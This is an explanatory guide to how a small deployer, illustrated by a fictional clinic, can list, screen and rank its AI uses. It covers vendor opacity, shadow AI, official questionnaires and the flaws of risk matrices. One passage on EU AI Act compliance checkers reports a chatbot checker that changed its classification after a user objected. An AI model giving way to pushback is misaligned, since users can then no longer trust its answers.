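# How small organisations should prioritise AI risks they cannot fully assess

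## What a small deployer can and cannot check

AI risk prioritisation means deciding which uses of AI an organisation should check first and which it will leave alone. Large companies can give the job to a dedicated team, but in clinics, schools, law firms, charities and small companies it usually falls to someone with another job. These smaller organisations buy their AI systems from vendors and cannot look inside them. Some of the most harmful failures are also so rare that one small organisation will never see enough cases to learn how often they happen.

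### Small deployers and their vendors

Under the European Commission's *SME definition*, a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet total of at most €10 million. A micro enterprise has fewer than 10 staff and at most €2 million on either measure. A firm that belongs to a larger group may have to include the group's figures. SMEs make up 99% of businesses. The definition covers enterprises, but a school or charity with 40 staff has much the same trouble finding someone to check its software.

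Nearly all of these organisations are deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* sets out the definitions in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer's vendor is often the provider, but may only be a reseller.

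A deployer can become a provider, which has more legal obligations, without noticing. TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for smaller firms from a publicly funded German project, classes a company that licenses a chatbot for its website as a deployer. A company that builds a tool on an open model such as Meta's Llama, and offers it to staff or customers under its own name, is a provider. As a general rule, the guide also treats a company as a provider if it only runs a language model on its own servers for its employees.

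### The clinic

Most of the difficulties are easier to see in one place, so take a clinic with 45 staff. It is fictional, and so are all its figures. By headcount it would be a small enterprise in the EU. It can spare 100 hours a year for checking AI, about two hours a week, and at $80 an hour that comes to $8,000. It licenses everything from vendors, which makes it a deployer throughout, and it uses AI in six ways:

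- A message sorter splits 30,000 patient messages a year into urgent and routine. One in 500 is truly urgent, so about 60 a year.
- A scribe drafts the clinical note from each consultation.
- A billing tool proposes the codes that go on claims.
- An agent, meaning software that takes actions as well as producing text, can change appointments and patient records.
- A CV screener filters the 150 people a year who apply for jobs.
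- Staff use a general chatbot for whatever they find it handy for.

Nobody at the clinic had to approve the last item. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, cites a 2024 report by Microsoft and LinkedIn, which found that 75% of employees already used AI at work, mostly without their employer's explicit approval.

### Risk, assurance and triage

Risk combines likelihood and severity. Likelihood is the chance that a particular harm happens in a given period, usually a year, and severity is how bad the harm would be. The AI Act defines risk this way. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, uses nearly the same words.

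Expected loss turns the combination into a number, by multiplying the probability of a failure in a year by the loss it would cause. A fault with a 1-in-10 yearly chance and a $5,000 cost has an expected loss of $500. So does a fault with a 1-in-1,000 chance and a $500,000 cost. For a clinic the two are nothing alike. It will meet the first about once a decade and absorb it. It will almost certainly never meet the second, and might have to close if it did. That second fault is a rare, severe failure: one that a single deployer is unlikely to see in a year and that does serious or irreversible harm when it comes. (Some harms, a patient's death being the obvious one, also resist being turned into dollars at all.)

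Assurance is work that produces evidence about whether a system is safe and reliable enough for its use. It can cover both how people built and run the system and what the system outputs. Kim (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, observes that few existing resources cover both, and offers a framework that does. The framework was tried at a large private firm and a public agency, with a document-tagging tool and a housing-allocation tool. A nurse who spends an hour rereading messages sorted by an AI tool is also doing assurance, on a smaller scale.

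Triage means deciding which risks get scarce assurance effort first and which get none. Giving some risks no effort is uncomfortable but unavoidable. NIST warns that an organisation with unrealistic hopes of eliminating risk may waste its resources.

"Proportionate" checks can mean checks scaled to how risky a use is, or checks scaled to an organisation's size or resources. EU law contains both ideas. In the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), which amends the AI Act, one recital calls for proportionality because smaller firms struggle with administrative burden, and extends some of their relief to companies that have just outgrown SME status. The next recital narrows the class of high-risk systems, citing the law's "risk-based approach". In Britain, the science and technology ministry, DSIT, drafted a single self-assessment tool for businesses. DSIT's *AI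 Management Essentials tool government response* reports that the consultation on the tool found that approaches to managing AI could vary significantly with an organisation's size and role.

The two principles both call for very little checking of a corner shop's spell checker, but they conflict for the clinic's message sorter. The sorter could miss a heart attack, which is a reason to check it heavily, but the clinic has only 45 staff and $8,000, which is a reason to check it lightly. The clinic's small size does not reduce the harm to a patient whose heart attack is missed.

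### Why a full assessment is out of reach

The clinic cannot examine the model behind any of its tools, or the data used to train it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which had new indicators and included several companies for the first time. IBM scored 95, so fuller disclosure is possible. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even outside assessors who are free of conflicts of interest often lack the access they need to assess risk, and a clinic with a standard licence has far less leverage than they do.

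A vendor can also change a system's instructions, filters or underlying model without changing the product's name or login page. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reviewed the public documentation of nine model providers to see what outsiders could learn about such changes. All nine offered versioned names for their models, and five documented a way to stay on one fixed version, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model now answering requests is the one the company evaluated. In the clearest example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while moving it through ten documented releases. Seven of the providers also ran a consumer chatbot, and none of them disclosed which dated version was behind it, which bears directly on the clinic's sixth use.

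One researcher did the scoring and the other audited the evidence, and both relied on what companies make public. Their results therefore measure disclosure, not how often systems change. For the clinic, poor disclosure is nearly as bad as frequent change, since it has no better source of information. The clinic may also be two steps removed from the company making the change. A scribe vendor may well build its product on another company's model, an arrangement common enough that the AI Act has a term for such a vendor, "downstream provider". The model's developer can then change how the scribe behaves without the vendor doing anything.

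Updates also make what staff have learned less reliable. *Update Opacity* (2026) argues that people learn through use when to trust a system and how to read its warnings, and that a silent change in its behaviour undermines this knowledge. Suppose a receptionist has learned that the sorter makes mistakes on very short messages, and so always rereads them. After an update, the sorter may instead make mistakes on long messages, which the receptionist is not in the habit of checking. Refusing all updates doesn't solve the problem, because a system that never changes gradually becomes less suited to the conditions it is used in.

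The third obstacle is that the clinic sees too few truly urgent messages, about 60 a year, to measure the miss rate precisely. If the sorter wrongly marks 1 in 100 of them as routine, the clinic can expect 0.6 misses a year and has a 55% chance of a clean year, with no misses (0.99 to the power of 60). At 1 in 1,000 the chance of a clean year is 94%, and at 1 in 20 it is under 5%. A clean year is therefore decent evidence that the sorter isn't terrible, but it does little to show whether the miss rate is 1 in 100 or a tenth of that, which is the difference the clinic would most like to know. Reading all 30,000 messages at a minute each would take 500 hours, five times the budget for all six uses. A vendor with 1,000 such clinics as customers would have 60,000 urgent messages a year to learn from, including about 600 misses at a rate of 1 in 100, provided that the clinics noticed and reported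 them.

Noticing problems takes people who know what to look for. Most guidance on AI tacitly assumes abundant resources, as CSET points out, but at a small firm the existing staff take on the AI work alongside their other duties. The shortage of expertise isn't limited to small firms. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and practitioner writing, found that the two most frequently reported challenges were gaps in skills and organisation and the difficulty of tracing a fault to its cause. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the same shortage from three workshops that NIST's AI centre held in 2025. One participant worried that organisations without enough experts would end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". The participants, about 200 of them from outside government, chose to attend,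 so their views don't show how widespread each problem is. But if specialists find the work hard, a practice manager with two hours a week will too.

Last, some outputs have no reference answer to check against. A second coder can usually settle whether a billing code is right. But a consultation note can be fluent and accurate in every sentence and still omit the one remark that mattered, and only the people who were in the room could tell. The chatbot is even harder to check because staff may ask it anything. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable reference answers, or ground truth, among the barriers to monitoring, and add that AI systems typically give varying outputs for the same input. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good, even for the same question.

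The clinic still knows things its vendors don't. NIST notes that developers often have no information about how customers use their systems, and a deployer's particular use can carry risks that the developer never considered. The clinic knows which patients write in broken English, which doctor signs notes without reading them, and exactly what the agent has permission to change. It can reread a sample of messages or compare proposed codes with a human coder's. CSET counts this closeness as an advantage of being small, because leaders can see more of the whole operation and respond faster when something goes wrong. The clinic can therefore check its own use of a system on its own cases, at a modest scale and for the version running that week.

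### Known and unknown probabilities

The clinic may have good grounds for a likelihood, or it may be guessing. It has good grounds for estimating how many messages will be urgent. If 1 in 500 has been urgent for years, the clinic can expect about 60 next year and would be surprised by fewer than 45 or more than 75. It can plan staffing around that total without knowing which messages will be urgent.

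The chance that the sorter misses one of them is of the second kind. The clinic has no long record to draw on, and any figure from the vendor comes from other patients and possibly an earlier version. Economists often call only the first kind "risk" and the second "uncertainty". Ordinary usage and the law call both risk, which makes it easy to put a made-up percentage in a spreadsheet and forget where it came from. NIST is clear that being unable to measure a risk doesn't make it high or low. The most common mistake is to enter "low" in the likelihood column because nothing has gone wrong yet. A small deployer would rarely see this kind of failure even with a mediocre system, so its absence so far doesn't show that the system is good.

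Small organisations can learn how often some AI systems fail by using them. Insurers reject wrongly coded claims, so within months the clinic will have a fair idea of how often the billing tool makes errors that insurers catch. Staff will find an urgent message wrongly sorted as routine when they reach it in the pile, perhaps days too late for the patient. The clinic will learn almost nothing about the CV screener's mistakes, because good applicants the tool wrongly filters out go to work elsewhere and the clinic never hears of it.

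If the clinic split its 100 hours evenly, each use would get a little under 17 hours, or about two working days a year. That is hard to defend when a mistake by the message sorter can kill a patient and a mistake by the billing tool mostly leads to disputes with insurers over money. But more time for one use means less for another, so the clinic has to decide what to check first and what to leave unchecked.

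## Listing AI uses and screening them for the worst outcome

The clinic's list of six AI uses is complete because the clinic is fictional. A real practice manager would have to compile their own list, and would most likely miss the tools that nobody at the clinic decided to buy.

### Finding every use

Organisations have long struggled with "shadow IT", meaning software that staff use without approval. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on spotting unapproved AI agents on company computers, cites a review of 107 studies, which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT there is. Small clinics seem to have the same problem, though a manager with 45 colleagues may be better informed than the IT chief of a large company. The Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, written with the Royal College of General Practitioners, reports a survey of 2,108 UK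 family doctors, 28% of whom used AI in their clinical work. Some 13% used only tools their practice provided, 11% used only tools they had found themselves, and 4% used both. So more than half of the doctors who used AI were using something their practice had not supplied, and the survey counts only those who reported it.

Staff may keep using public chatbots even when they have an approved tool. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study of critical infrastructure organisations, many participants had a sanctioned tool, usually Microsoft Copilot, but it had not fully replaced public chatbots. Most of the unapproved use was reading, drafting and looking things up, and little of it involved AI acting on its own. That is somewhat reassuring for a bank, but in a clinic, looking something up can mean looking up a dose. Of the doctors who told the Nuffield Trust what they used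 AI for, 28% listed clinical decisions.

AI also comes built into software the organisation already has. In the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), 31% of small businesses that used AI said it was integrated into their existing systems, against 57% of large ones. Small firms may have less integrated AI, but they may also have AI features they don't know about. Similarly, the survey report says some firms may not have known that their own websites collected personal data through cookies.

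No single source will therefore turn up everything, and a small organisation can combine four:

1. Go through a year of invoices, subscriptions and expense claims, and list all the software on them.
2. Write to each vendor and ask which features use AI, whether they are on by default, whose model they run on, and whether the vendor will give notice before adding more.
3. Ask every member of staff, including part-timers, which task they last used an AI tool for. "Do you use unapproved software?" will get a worse answer.
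4. Follow one patient, pupil or client through the organisation, from first contact to final bill, and note what software handles the case at each step.

Staff will only answer honestly if the answer doesn't get them into trouble. Organisations can respond to an unapproved tool without banning it. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a study that followed 27 shadow systems after their discovery, in which organisations phased some out, replaced others, and kept the rest under proper management.

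### What to write down

The entry on the list should be a use. One tool may need several entries, because, as the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* points out, drafting marketing emails with an AI tool is different from assessing job applicants with it. The National AI Centre is an Australian government body, and its guidance sets out six basic practices for organisations new to AI. The National AI Centre's *AI register template* (2026) has twelve fields, which is a lot for a practice manager with two hours a week. (Several field descriptions in that file sit one row too high. The National AI Centre's *AI systems register template* (2025) has them in the right place.)

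Five fields are enough to start: purpose, data, people affected, owner and vendor. For the message sorter, the purpose is to mark patient messages as urgent or routine. The data are the messages and the patients' contact details, and the people affected are all patients who write in. The owner should be someone who sees the tool's results, so the lead nurse is a better choice here than the IT contractor. The vendor entry should include a contact who answers emails. The template also has a version number field, but for many tools the clinic can only write "unknown".

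The list goes out of date whenever a vendor adds an AI feature. AI Forum New Zealand's *Implement AI Risk Assessments* recommends screening AI when buying it, even from an existing supplier. For a small organisation, a contract renewal is a convenient time to do this, since somebody has to look at the software then anyway.

### Five screening questions

Screening aims to "triage rather than block", as the industry association AI Forum New Zealand puts it. A few minutes per use should be enough to separate the uses that need attention from those that can wait. Five questions cover most of what the screening needs to establish.

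1. What is the worst credible outcome? An outcome is credible if someone can tell the story in a few ordinary steps. The sorter marks a message about chest pain as routine on Friday, nobody opens the routine pile until Monday, and the patient dies on Sunday. A story that needs three unrelated coincidences doesn't count.
2. Can it be undone? The clinic can resubmit a wrong claim. It cannot take back a drug that a patient has swallowed, or a medical record that someone has pasted into a public chatbot.
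3. Can the system act without a person approving? Approval counts only if the person has the time and the information to refuse. A doctor who signs notes without reading them isn't approving anything.
4. Would anyone notice a failure? The answer should be a name and a delay, such as "the receptionist, within a day". If nobody can supply a name, the answer is no.
5. How many people are exposed? A careless employee makes mistakes one at a time, but a faulty update can affect everyone the system handles on the same morning.

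None of the questions is about likelihood, partly because the clinic sees too few urgent messages to measure how often the sorter misses one. The worst outcome is the same whatever the miss rate, and a nurse can describe it in a minute.

Asking about severity first also keeps the discussion from ending too early. When someone starts with "how likely is that?", the answer is usually "very unlikely", and nobody goes on to ask what would happen next. Severity is also more stable than likelihood. A vendor's update can change the miss rate overnight, but the worst outcome depends mostly on what the clinic uses the sorter for.

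Putting severity first has two drawbacks. The first is that almost any tool could kill someone in a contrived enough scenario, such as a spell checker dropping the word "not" from a discharge letter. Flagging every use would make the screening pointless, so the word "credible" has to exclude many scenarios, and sensible people will sometimes disagree about which ones. The second is that frequent, moderate losses get less attention than their yearly total deserves. This is tolerable when the losses are easy to see, as when insurers reject claims, but less so when they are hidden, which is why the fourth question is included. The National AI Centre gives the example of a biased shortlisting tool that could reject hundreds of qualified candidates before anyone notices.

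Here are the clinic's answers:

| Use | Worst credible outcome | Can it be undone? | Acts without approval? | Would anyone notice? | People exposed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message sorter | A patient with a heart attack waits in the routine pile and dies | No | Yes | Yes, but perhaps days late | Everyone who writes in; about 60 urgent messages |
| Scribe | A note omits an allergy, and a later prescription causes a severe reaction | The note can, the injury may not | No, provided the doctor reads the note | Rarely; only those in the room know what is missing | Every patient whose consultation it records |
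| Billing tool | Months of overcharging, then a demand for repayment | Mostly, with money | No, if a person checks the codes | Insurers catch some errors | Every patient the clinic bills for |
| Agent | It overwrites records or cancels follow-up appointments for many patients | Only with good logs and backups | Yes | Mass errors quickly, single ones perhaps never | Potentially every patient on file |
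| CV screener | It filters out good applicants unfairly, perhaps from one group | Rarely; someone else has the job | Yes, if nobody reads the rejected CVs | Almost never | 150 applicants |
| Chatbot | A nurse acts on a wrong dose, or someone pastes in patient records | No | No; staff act on its answers | A wrong dose perhaps, a leak rarely | Unknown |

The message sorter and the agent rank highest, since both can do irreversible harm before anyone checks their work. The scribe ranks just below them because its safeguard is a doctor reading what it writes, and at least one doctor at this clinic doesn't. The billing tool can wait. The CV screener can't kill anyone, but its errors are permanent and nearly invisible, so it ranks above the billing tool even though it affects far fewer people.

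The clinic can't place the chatbot without knowing what staff use it for, and asking them is easier than any test. Some answers are also easy to change. If the agent needs a receptionist's approval before it cancels anything, its row looks much better, even without any testing. An organisation that wants a finer ranking has to consider likelihood again, usually with a scoring grid.

### What the official guides leave out

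Governments have written questionnaires for this purpose, and a small organisation might reasonably prefer one of those to five questions of its own. Three are meant for ordinary businesses, and they cover surprisingly different topics.

The British one, DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool*, was a draft self-assessment in ten parts. DSIT consulted on it from November 2024, received 65 responses, and announced in February 2026 that it would not publish the tool. Respondents mostly liked it, but some thought certain questions implied too much governance for a small firm. Others pointed out that companies buying AI often can't see their vendors' training data or internal processes. One question is whether the buyer holds records of the full extent of the data used to train a bought-in system, and the clinic would have to answer "not for any". DSIT now plans guidance specifically for smaller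 firms that deploy AI. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September, is for project teams that may include data scientists, engineers and change managers, none of whom the clinic has.

Australia's National AI Centre has published *AI screening questions* (2026), a set of seven yes-or-no questions to use before a full risk assessment, "but not instead of one". A yes to any of them means that the use may need closer oversight. The questions cover sensitive data, unsupervised contact with users, autonomous action, vulnerable people, regulated areas and legal effects, harm that is hard to reverse, and tools with many purposes.

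The guide most clearly aimed at small firms is *Artificial intelligence guide for small businesses* (2026), which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) produced with the Australian Signals Directorate and an Australian small-business council. It ends with a nine-line checklist.

| | DSIT draft | National AI Centre screening questions | Australian Signals Directorate checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
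| Listing AI uses | Yes, including what share of systems is on record | In a separate register | No |
| Worst outcome | Only whether a process exists for assessing impacts | Indirectly, through vulnerable people and legal effects | No |
| Can it be undone? | No | Yes | No |
| Acts without approval? | No | Yes | No |
| Would anyone notice? | Whether the firm monitors for failures and has reporting channels | No | Partly; whether the user knows how to fact-check outputs |
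| People exposed | No | Only in the phrase "at scale" | No |

The British draft is mostly about whether the organisation has processes. A clinic could truthfully answer that it has processes for impact and risk assessment without ever having considered chest pain. The draft does include one useful question missing from the other two lists, which is whether the organisation has defined the conditions under which it would stop using a system. That is worth settling before a failure, while nobody yet has a reason to defend the tool.

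The Australian questions come closest to the clinic's needs, but they don't help it choose between its six AI uses, because all six get at least one yes. Five handle personal data about patients or applicants, and the sixth, the chatbot, is a general-purpose tool. In healthcare, a screen like this will flag nearly everything. The National AI Centre invites organisations to adapt the questions and suggests that those in healthcare might add health outcomes. That would help if the added question distinguished uses that could cause death from those that could only cause inconvenience.

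The Australian guidance also leaves a gap for organisations like the clinic, which is new to AI governance but has a high-risk use. The basic version is for organisations that are new to AI governance or use AI in low-risk ways, and the Centre refers those with mature governance or high-risk uses to a fuller version. The clinic fits both descriptions. Its situation is not unusual, since any small organisation can buy a powerful tool by subscription.

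The small-business checklist comes from cyber security agencies, and most of its lines concern data, the vendor's security and what to do after an incident. These risks are real, and the guide describes a contractor who uploaded the names, contact details and health records of people in a government programme to an AI system in 2025. The body of the guide also recommends human involvement in high-stakes decisions and a qualified reviewer for a chatbot's medical advice. But a busy reader who used only the checklist could tick all nine lines for the message sorter without considering that it might miss an emergency.

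### Using a compliance checker as the only screen

Some organisations will skip the guides and use a website that classifies their AI system under the EU's AI Act. One such site had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) selected 12 of 45 such tools for *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They wrote six scenarios, each aimed at a different branch of the law: emotion recognition at work, CV screening, a shop's chatbot, a supplier of general-purpose models, a spam filter and a research-only model. They ran every scenario through each of the eight tools that were questionnaires, producing 48 reports.

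The tools covered legal categories much better than the duties that follow from them. Ten of the 12 covered the rules on prohibited practices and on which systems count as high-risk. Only four or five covered each of the duties on risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Seven of the eight questionnaires, the format a busy manager is most likely to choose, covered none of these duties. Only five of the 12 tools covered the obligations of deployers, and half of the questionnaires produced reports that did not establish the user's role. A clinic checking its CV screener could therefore receive a list of the vendor's duties.

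The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may", and the averages for individual tools ranged from 34% to 92%. A program counted the hedges using a list of 213 cues, so the figure measures only wording, and some hedging is appropriate in a legal text written without all the facts. According to Tao and colleagues, the problem is that the reports often failed to separate doubt about the law from missing facts the user could have supplied. The reports gave few instructions too. Of 220 sentences containing words like "must" or "should", 168 did not tell the reader what to do.

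None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers made sense. One chatbot-based checker wrongly classified a scenario as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The user was right, but the checker might well also change a correct answer if a user objected to it.

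Tao and colleagues tested only free services, although paying generally bought consultancy or other software, not a better checker. They used only six scenarios and had no definitive legal answer key, so their results show what the tools covered but not how often they were wrong. They inspected the tools in September 2025, before the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act. Some tools have probably improved since, and any that haven't kept up with the amendments will have got worse.

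Tao and colleagues recommend treating the checkers as first-pass orientation, never as evidence of compliance. The checkers also pose a problem for triage, because a legal category is a poor guide to what can go wrong in a particular clinic. The European Commission's materials put spam filters in the minimal-risk class. A practice manager who described the message sorter as software that sorts incoming mail could easily get the same result, and the tool would not check the description. The clinic should answer its own five questions first, then use a checker to find out which legal duties to ask about. The message sorter should stay at the top of the list even if the checker returns "minimal risk" for it.

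## Scoring risks with a matrix

The five screening questions put the message sorter and the agent at the top of the clinic's list without considering how likely any failure is. The usual way to account for likelihood is a risk matrix, a grid that combines a likelihood category and a severity category into a priority rating. Hospitals, armies and oil companies use matrices, and most people can learn the method in ten minutes. But a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order, as it does with two of the clinic's risks.

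### Building a five-by-five grid

The UK government's AI Risk Management Toolkit, written for public bodies, prescribes a typical risk matrix. A team lists what could go wrong and scores each item from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, the toolkit's word for severity. The risk score is likelihood multiplied by impact.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact, measured by financial loss |
|---|---|---|
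| 1 | Rare: under 5% | Negligible: under £10,000 |
| 2 | Unlikely: 5% to 20% | Minor: £10,000 to £50,000 |
| 3 | Possible: 20% to 50% | Moderate: £50,000 to £200,000 |
| 4 | Likely: 50% to 80% | Major: £200,000 to £1 million |
| 5 | Almost certain: over 80% | Catastrophic: over £1 million |

The toolkit has similar bands for impacts other than money, including downtime, staff turnover, delays, complaints and press coverage. When a risk has several effects, the team can weight them or take the highest score. It then compares the results with the organisation's risk appetite, meaning the level of risk the organisation has decided to accept.

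The grid has 25 cells, but multiplication produces only 14 different scores. Most organisations colour the cells. The clinic makes scores up to 5 green, 6 to 12 yellow, and 15 or more red. According to *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, green usually means tolerable in workplace safety and red usually means intolerable. Yellow means that the organisation should reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable before deciding. The colours work better as indicators than as rules, though people often state them as rules.

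### Billing errors and lost records

The clinic's billing tool makes about 400 errors a year, and each costs $20 to fix. The agent could destroy the patient records, which would cost about $2 million. The clinic estimates the chance of this at 1% a year.

Billing errors are almost certain, so they get 5 for likelihood. They cost $8,000 a year, which is in the lowest money band, but correcting 400 claims also takes staff time, and the toolkit rates a minor diversion of resources as 2. The clinic uses the higher impact score, so billing errors get 5 × 2 = 10, which is yellow. Losing the records is rare and catastrophic, so it gets 1 × 5 = 5, which is green. A manager working down the list would deal with billing first.

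Ranking by expected loss gives the opposite order. Billing errors cost 400 × $20 = $8,000 a year, while a 1% chance of losing $2 million costs an average of $20,000 a year.

The order reverses because both scales compress large differences, and the impact scale compresses them more. Billing errors are about 100 times as likely as the loss of the records, but their likelihood score is only five times as high, so the gap shrinks 20-fold. The records loss is 250 times as large as a year of billing errors, but its impact score is only two and a half times as high, so that gap shrinks 100-fold. The records loss therefore gets half the score of the billing errors, even though it is two and a half times as large a risk.

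The "rare" band is also very wide. If the loss is $2 million, a probability under 5% means an expected loss of anything from almost nothing to $100,000 a year. The two risks are equal when the chance of losing the records is 0.4%, well inside the band, so knowing that the event is rare doesn't settle which risk is larger. The clinic's 1% is also a guess. If the true figure were 0.1%, the expected loss would be $2,000 and billing would rightly rank higher. The toolkit's likelihood table doesn't give a period either. Over ten years, a 1% yearly chance adds up to nearly 10%, which counts as "unlikely", so the score for the records doubles although nothing about the agent has changed.

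Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, calls this kind of reversal risk inversion and gives an example without money. A car leaks half a litre of oil a week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On Krisper's scales the car scores 6 and the plane 4. The plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car 26. (Krisper puts the car at about 100, which doesn't affect the order.)

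Giving severity more weight than likelihood may not stop a matrix from ranking a frequent minor risk above a rare catastrophic one. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army matrix that weights severity at 0.6 and likelihood at 0.4. An almost certain event with marginal consequences scores 3.2 on it, and a catastrophic event that almost never happens scores 2.8.

### Cox's conditions for colouring the cells

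The best-known mathematical critique, Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs get the same rating even when one hazard is far larger than the other, a problem known as range compression. Other pairs get different ratings, but their cells cover overlapping ranges of risk, so the smaller risk may get the higher rating.

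Cox then worked out what a matrix needs if it is to get at least the extremes right. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that goes through the argument, sets out three conditions:

- **Weak consistency.** Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness.** A small rise in likelihood and severity can't take a risk straight from green to red. It has to pass through another colour on the way.
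- **Consistent colouring.** Risks of equal size get the same colour. No grid can achieve this throughout, so Cox requires it only of red and green.

These requirements rule out most colour schemes. All the combinations with the same expected loss lie on a line. For example, a 1% chance of losing $2 million, a 10% chance of losing $200,000 and a certain loss of $20,000 are on the same line. It slopes downwards, since a larger loss needs a smaller probability to give the same product. The borders between cells are vertical or horizontal, so the line always crosses them at an angle. Near any border, some risks in the lower-rated cell are therefore larger than some in the higher-rated one, so a red cell can never share an edge with a green one.

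A red cell can't appear in the bottom row either, where likelihood is lowest. That row's likelihood band goes down to zero, so even the cell for rare catastrophes includes some with a tiny expected loss. A 0.01% chance of losing $2 million in a year costs $200 a year on average. A 4% chance of losing $9,000 costs $360 a year and belongs in the bottom left-hand cell, which is green. If the catastrophe cell were red, the matrix would rate the $200 risk above the $360 one.

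Together, the three conditions require every cell in the bottom row and left-hand column to be green, and allow no red in the next row or column. A three-colour matrix of 3 by 3 or 4 by 4 cells can therefore be coloured in only one way. Krisper reports two permissible colourings for a 5 by 5 matrix with evenly spaced scales.

A matrix that meets Cox's conditions always shows a rare catastrophe in green, so the clinic can't fix the colour of its lost records with a better colour scheme. For a small deployer, this is the most uncomfortable part of Cox's work. The toolkit's bands can't meet the conditions under any scheme, because the top impact band has no upper limit. The clinic's grid colours a 4% annual chance of losing £5 million green and an 85% annual chance of losing £60,000 red, although the average yearly loss is £200,000 for the first and £51,000 for the second.

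### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox's harshest finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning worse than a random order, for hazards that become less likely as they become more severe. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) explain Cox's example in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* It is a 2 by 2 matrix that rates a hazard "low" if likelihood and severity are both low, "high" if both are high, and "medium" otherwise.

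Suppose that likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, that the border between low and high is at 0.5, and that the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with 0.375 on each scale is rated "low", and its risk is 0.375 × 0.375, or about 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a likelihood of 0.05 is rated "medium", but its risk is only 0.035. Every medium risk here is smaller than every low one, so the matrix would put any pair of a low and a medium hazard in the wrong order, while tossing a coin would get half of these pairs right on average.

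AI failures probably follow this pattern often. Vatanpour and colleagues note that risk management has made hazards with serious consequences rarer, and something similar happens with software. A scribe that regularly left out allergies would soon lose its customers, but one that regularly misspelled street names might keep them for years. Severe outcomes also tend to require several things to go wrong together. A patient dies only if the sorter misses the message and nobody opens the routine pile in time. Organisations also add approval steps where mistakes would be worst, which makes those mistakes less likely.

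There are exceptions. The CV screener's mistakes may be both frequent and serious, since hidden mistakes go uncorrected. A newly installed agent may also have frequent, serious faults until someone has had time to find them.

It is less clear how much the problem matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian data. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, yet the matrix ordered the low and medium risks correctly, though its "low" rating covered a thousandfold range of risk. It misranked risks only after the researchers added four artificial hazards, generated from a curve they had fitted to the real ones. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case. The test was small, and the severity figures came from judgement. The matrix also had logarithmic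 categories, each covering values ten times as large as the one before, so it was better suited to the task than the toolkit's grid would be.

### Scales, cut-offs and readers

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel examined how the oil and gas industry uses risk matrices. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), an article in JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, summarises their paper. The three researchers searched the industry's literature, found 527 papers, and narrowed them to 30 that recommended matrices and showed one in use. Most of the 30 coloured the cells inconsistently, for instance with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Broad top categories were another problem. In one typical scheme, a $50 billion loss, about the scale of BP's Macondo blowout, would score the same as a loss of just over $20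 million.

Five of the 30 papers numbered their scales downwards, so that a low score meant a likely or serious event, and the rest numbered them upwards. When scores are multiplied, the direction can change the ranking, though it shouldn't. Suppose the clinic scores the loss of its records 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and a dispute with an insurer 2 and 3. The dispute comes first, by 6 to 5. If both scales are numbered downwards instead, 1 becomes 5, 2 becomes 4, and so on. The records then score 5 × 1 = 5 and the dispute scores 4 × 3 = 12, so the records come first, because low scores are now the serious ones. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a drilling example from a talk by Bratvold, in which reversing the scale changed whether severe losses or blowout prevention had priority.

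Krisper explains that the numbers 1 to 5 are only ranks, and multiplying ranks has no defined meaning. Multiplying "rare" by "catastrophic" seems reasonable only because the words have numbers attached.

Priorities also depend on where the cut-offs fall. If the toolkit's "rare" band ended at 1% instead of 5%, the lost records would count as "unlikely", score 10 and tie with billing. Thomas and colleagues found that small changes in the ranges could greatly change priorities, although not under every scoring arrangement.

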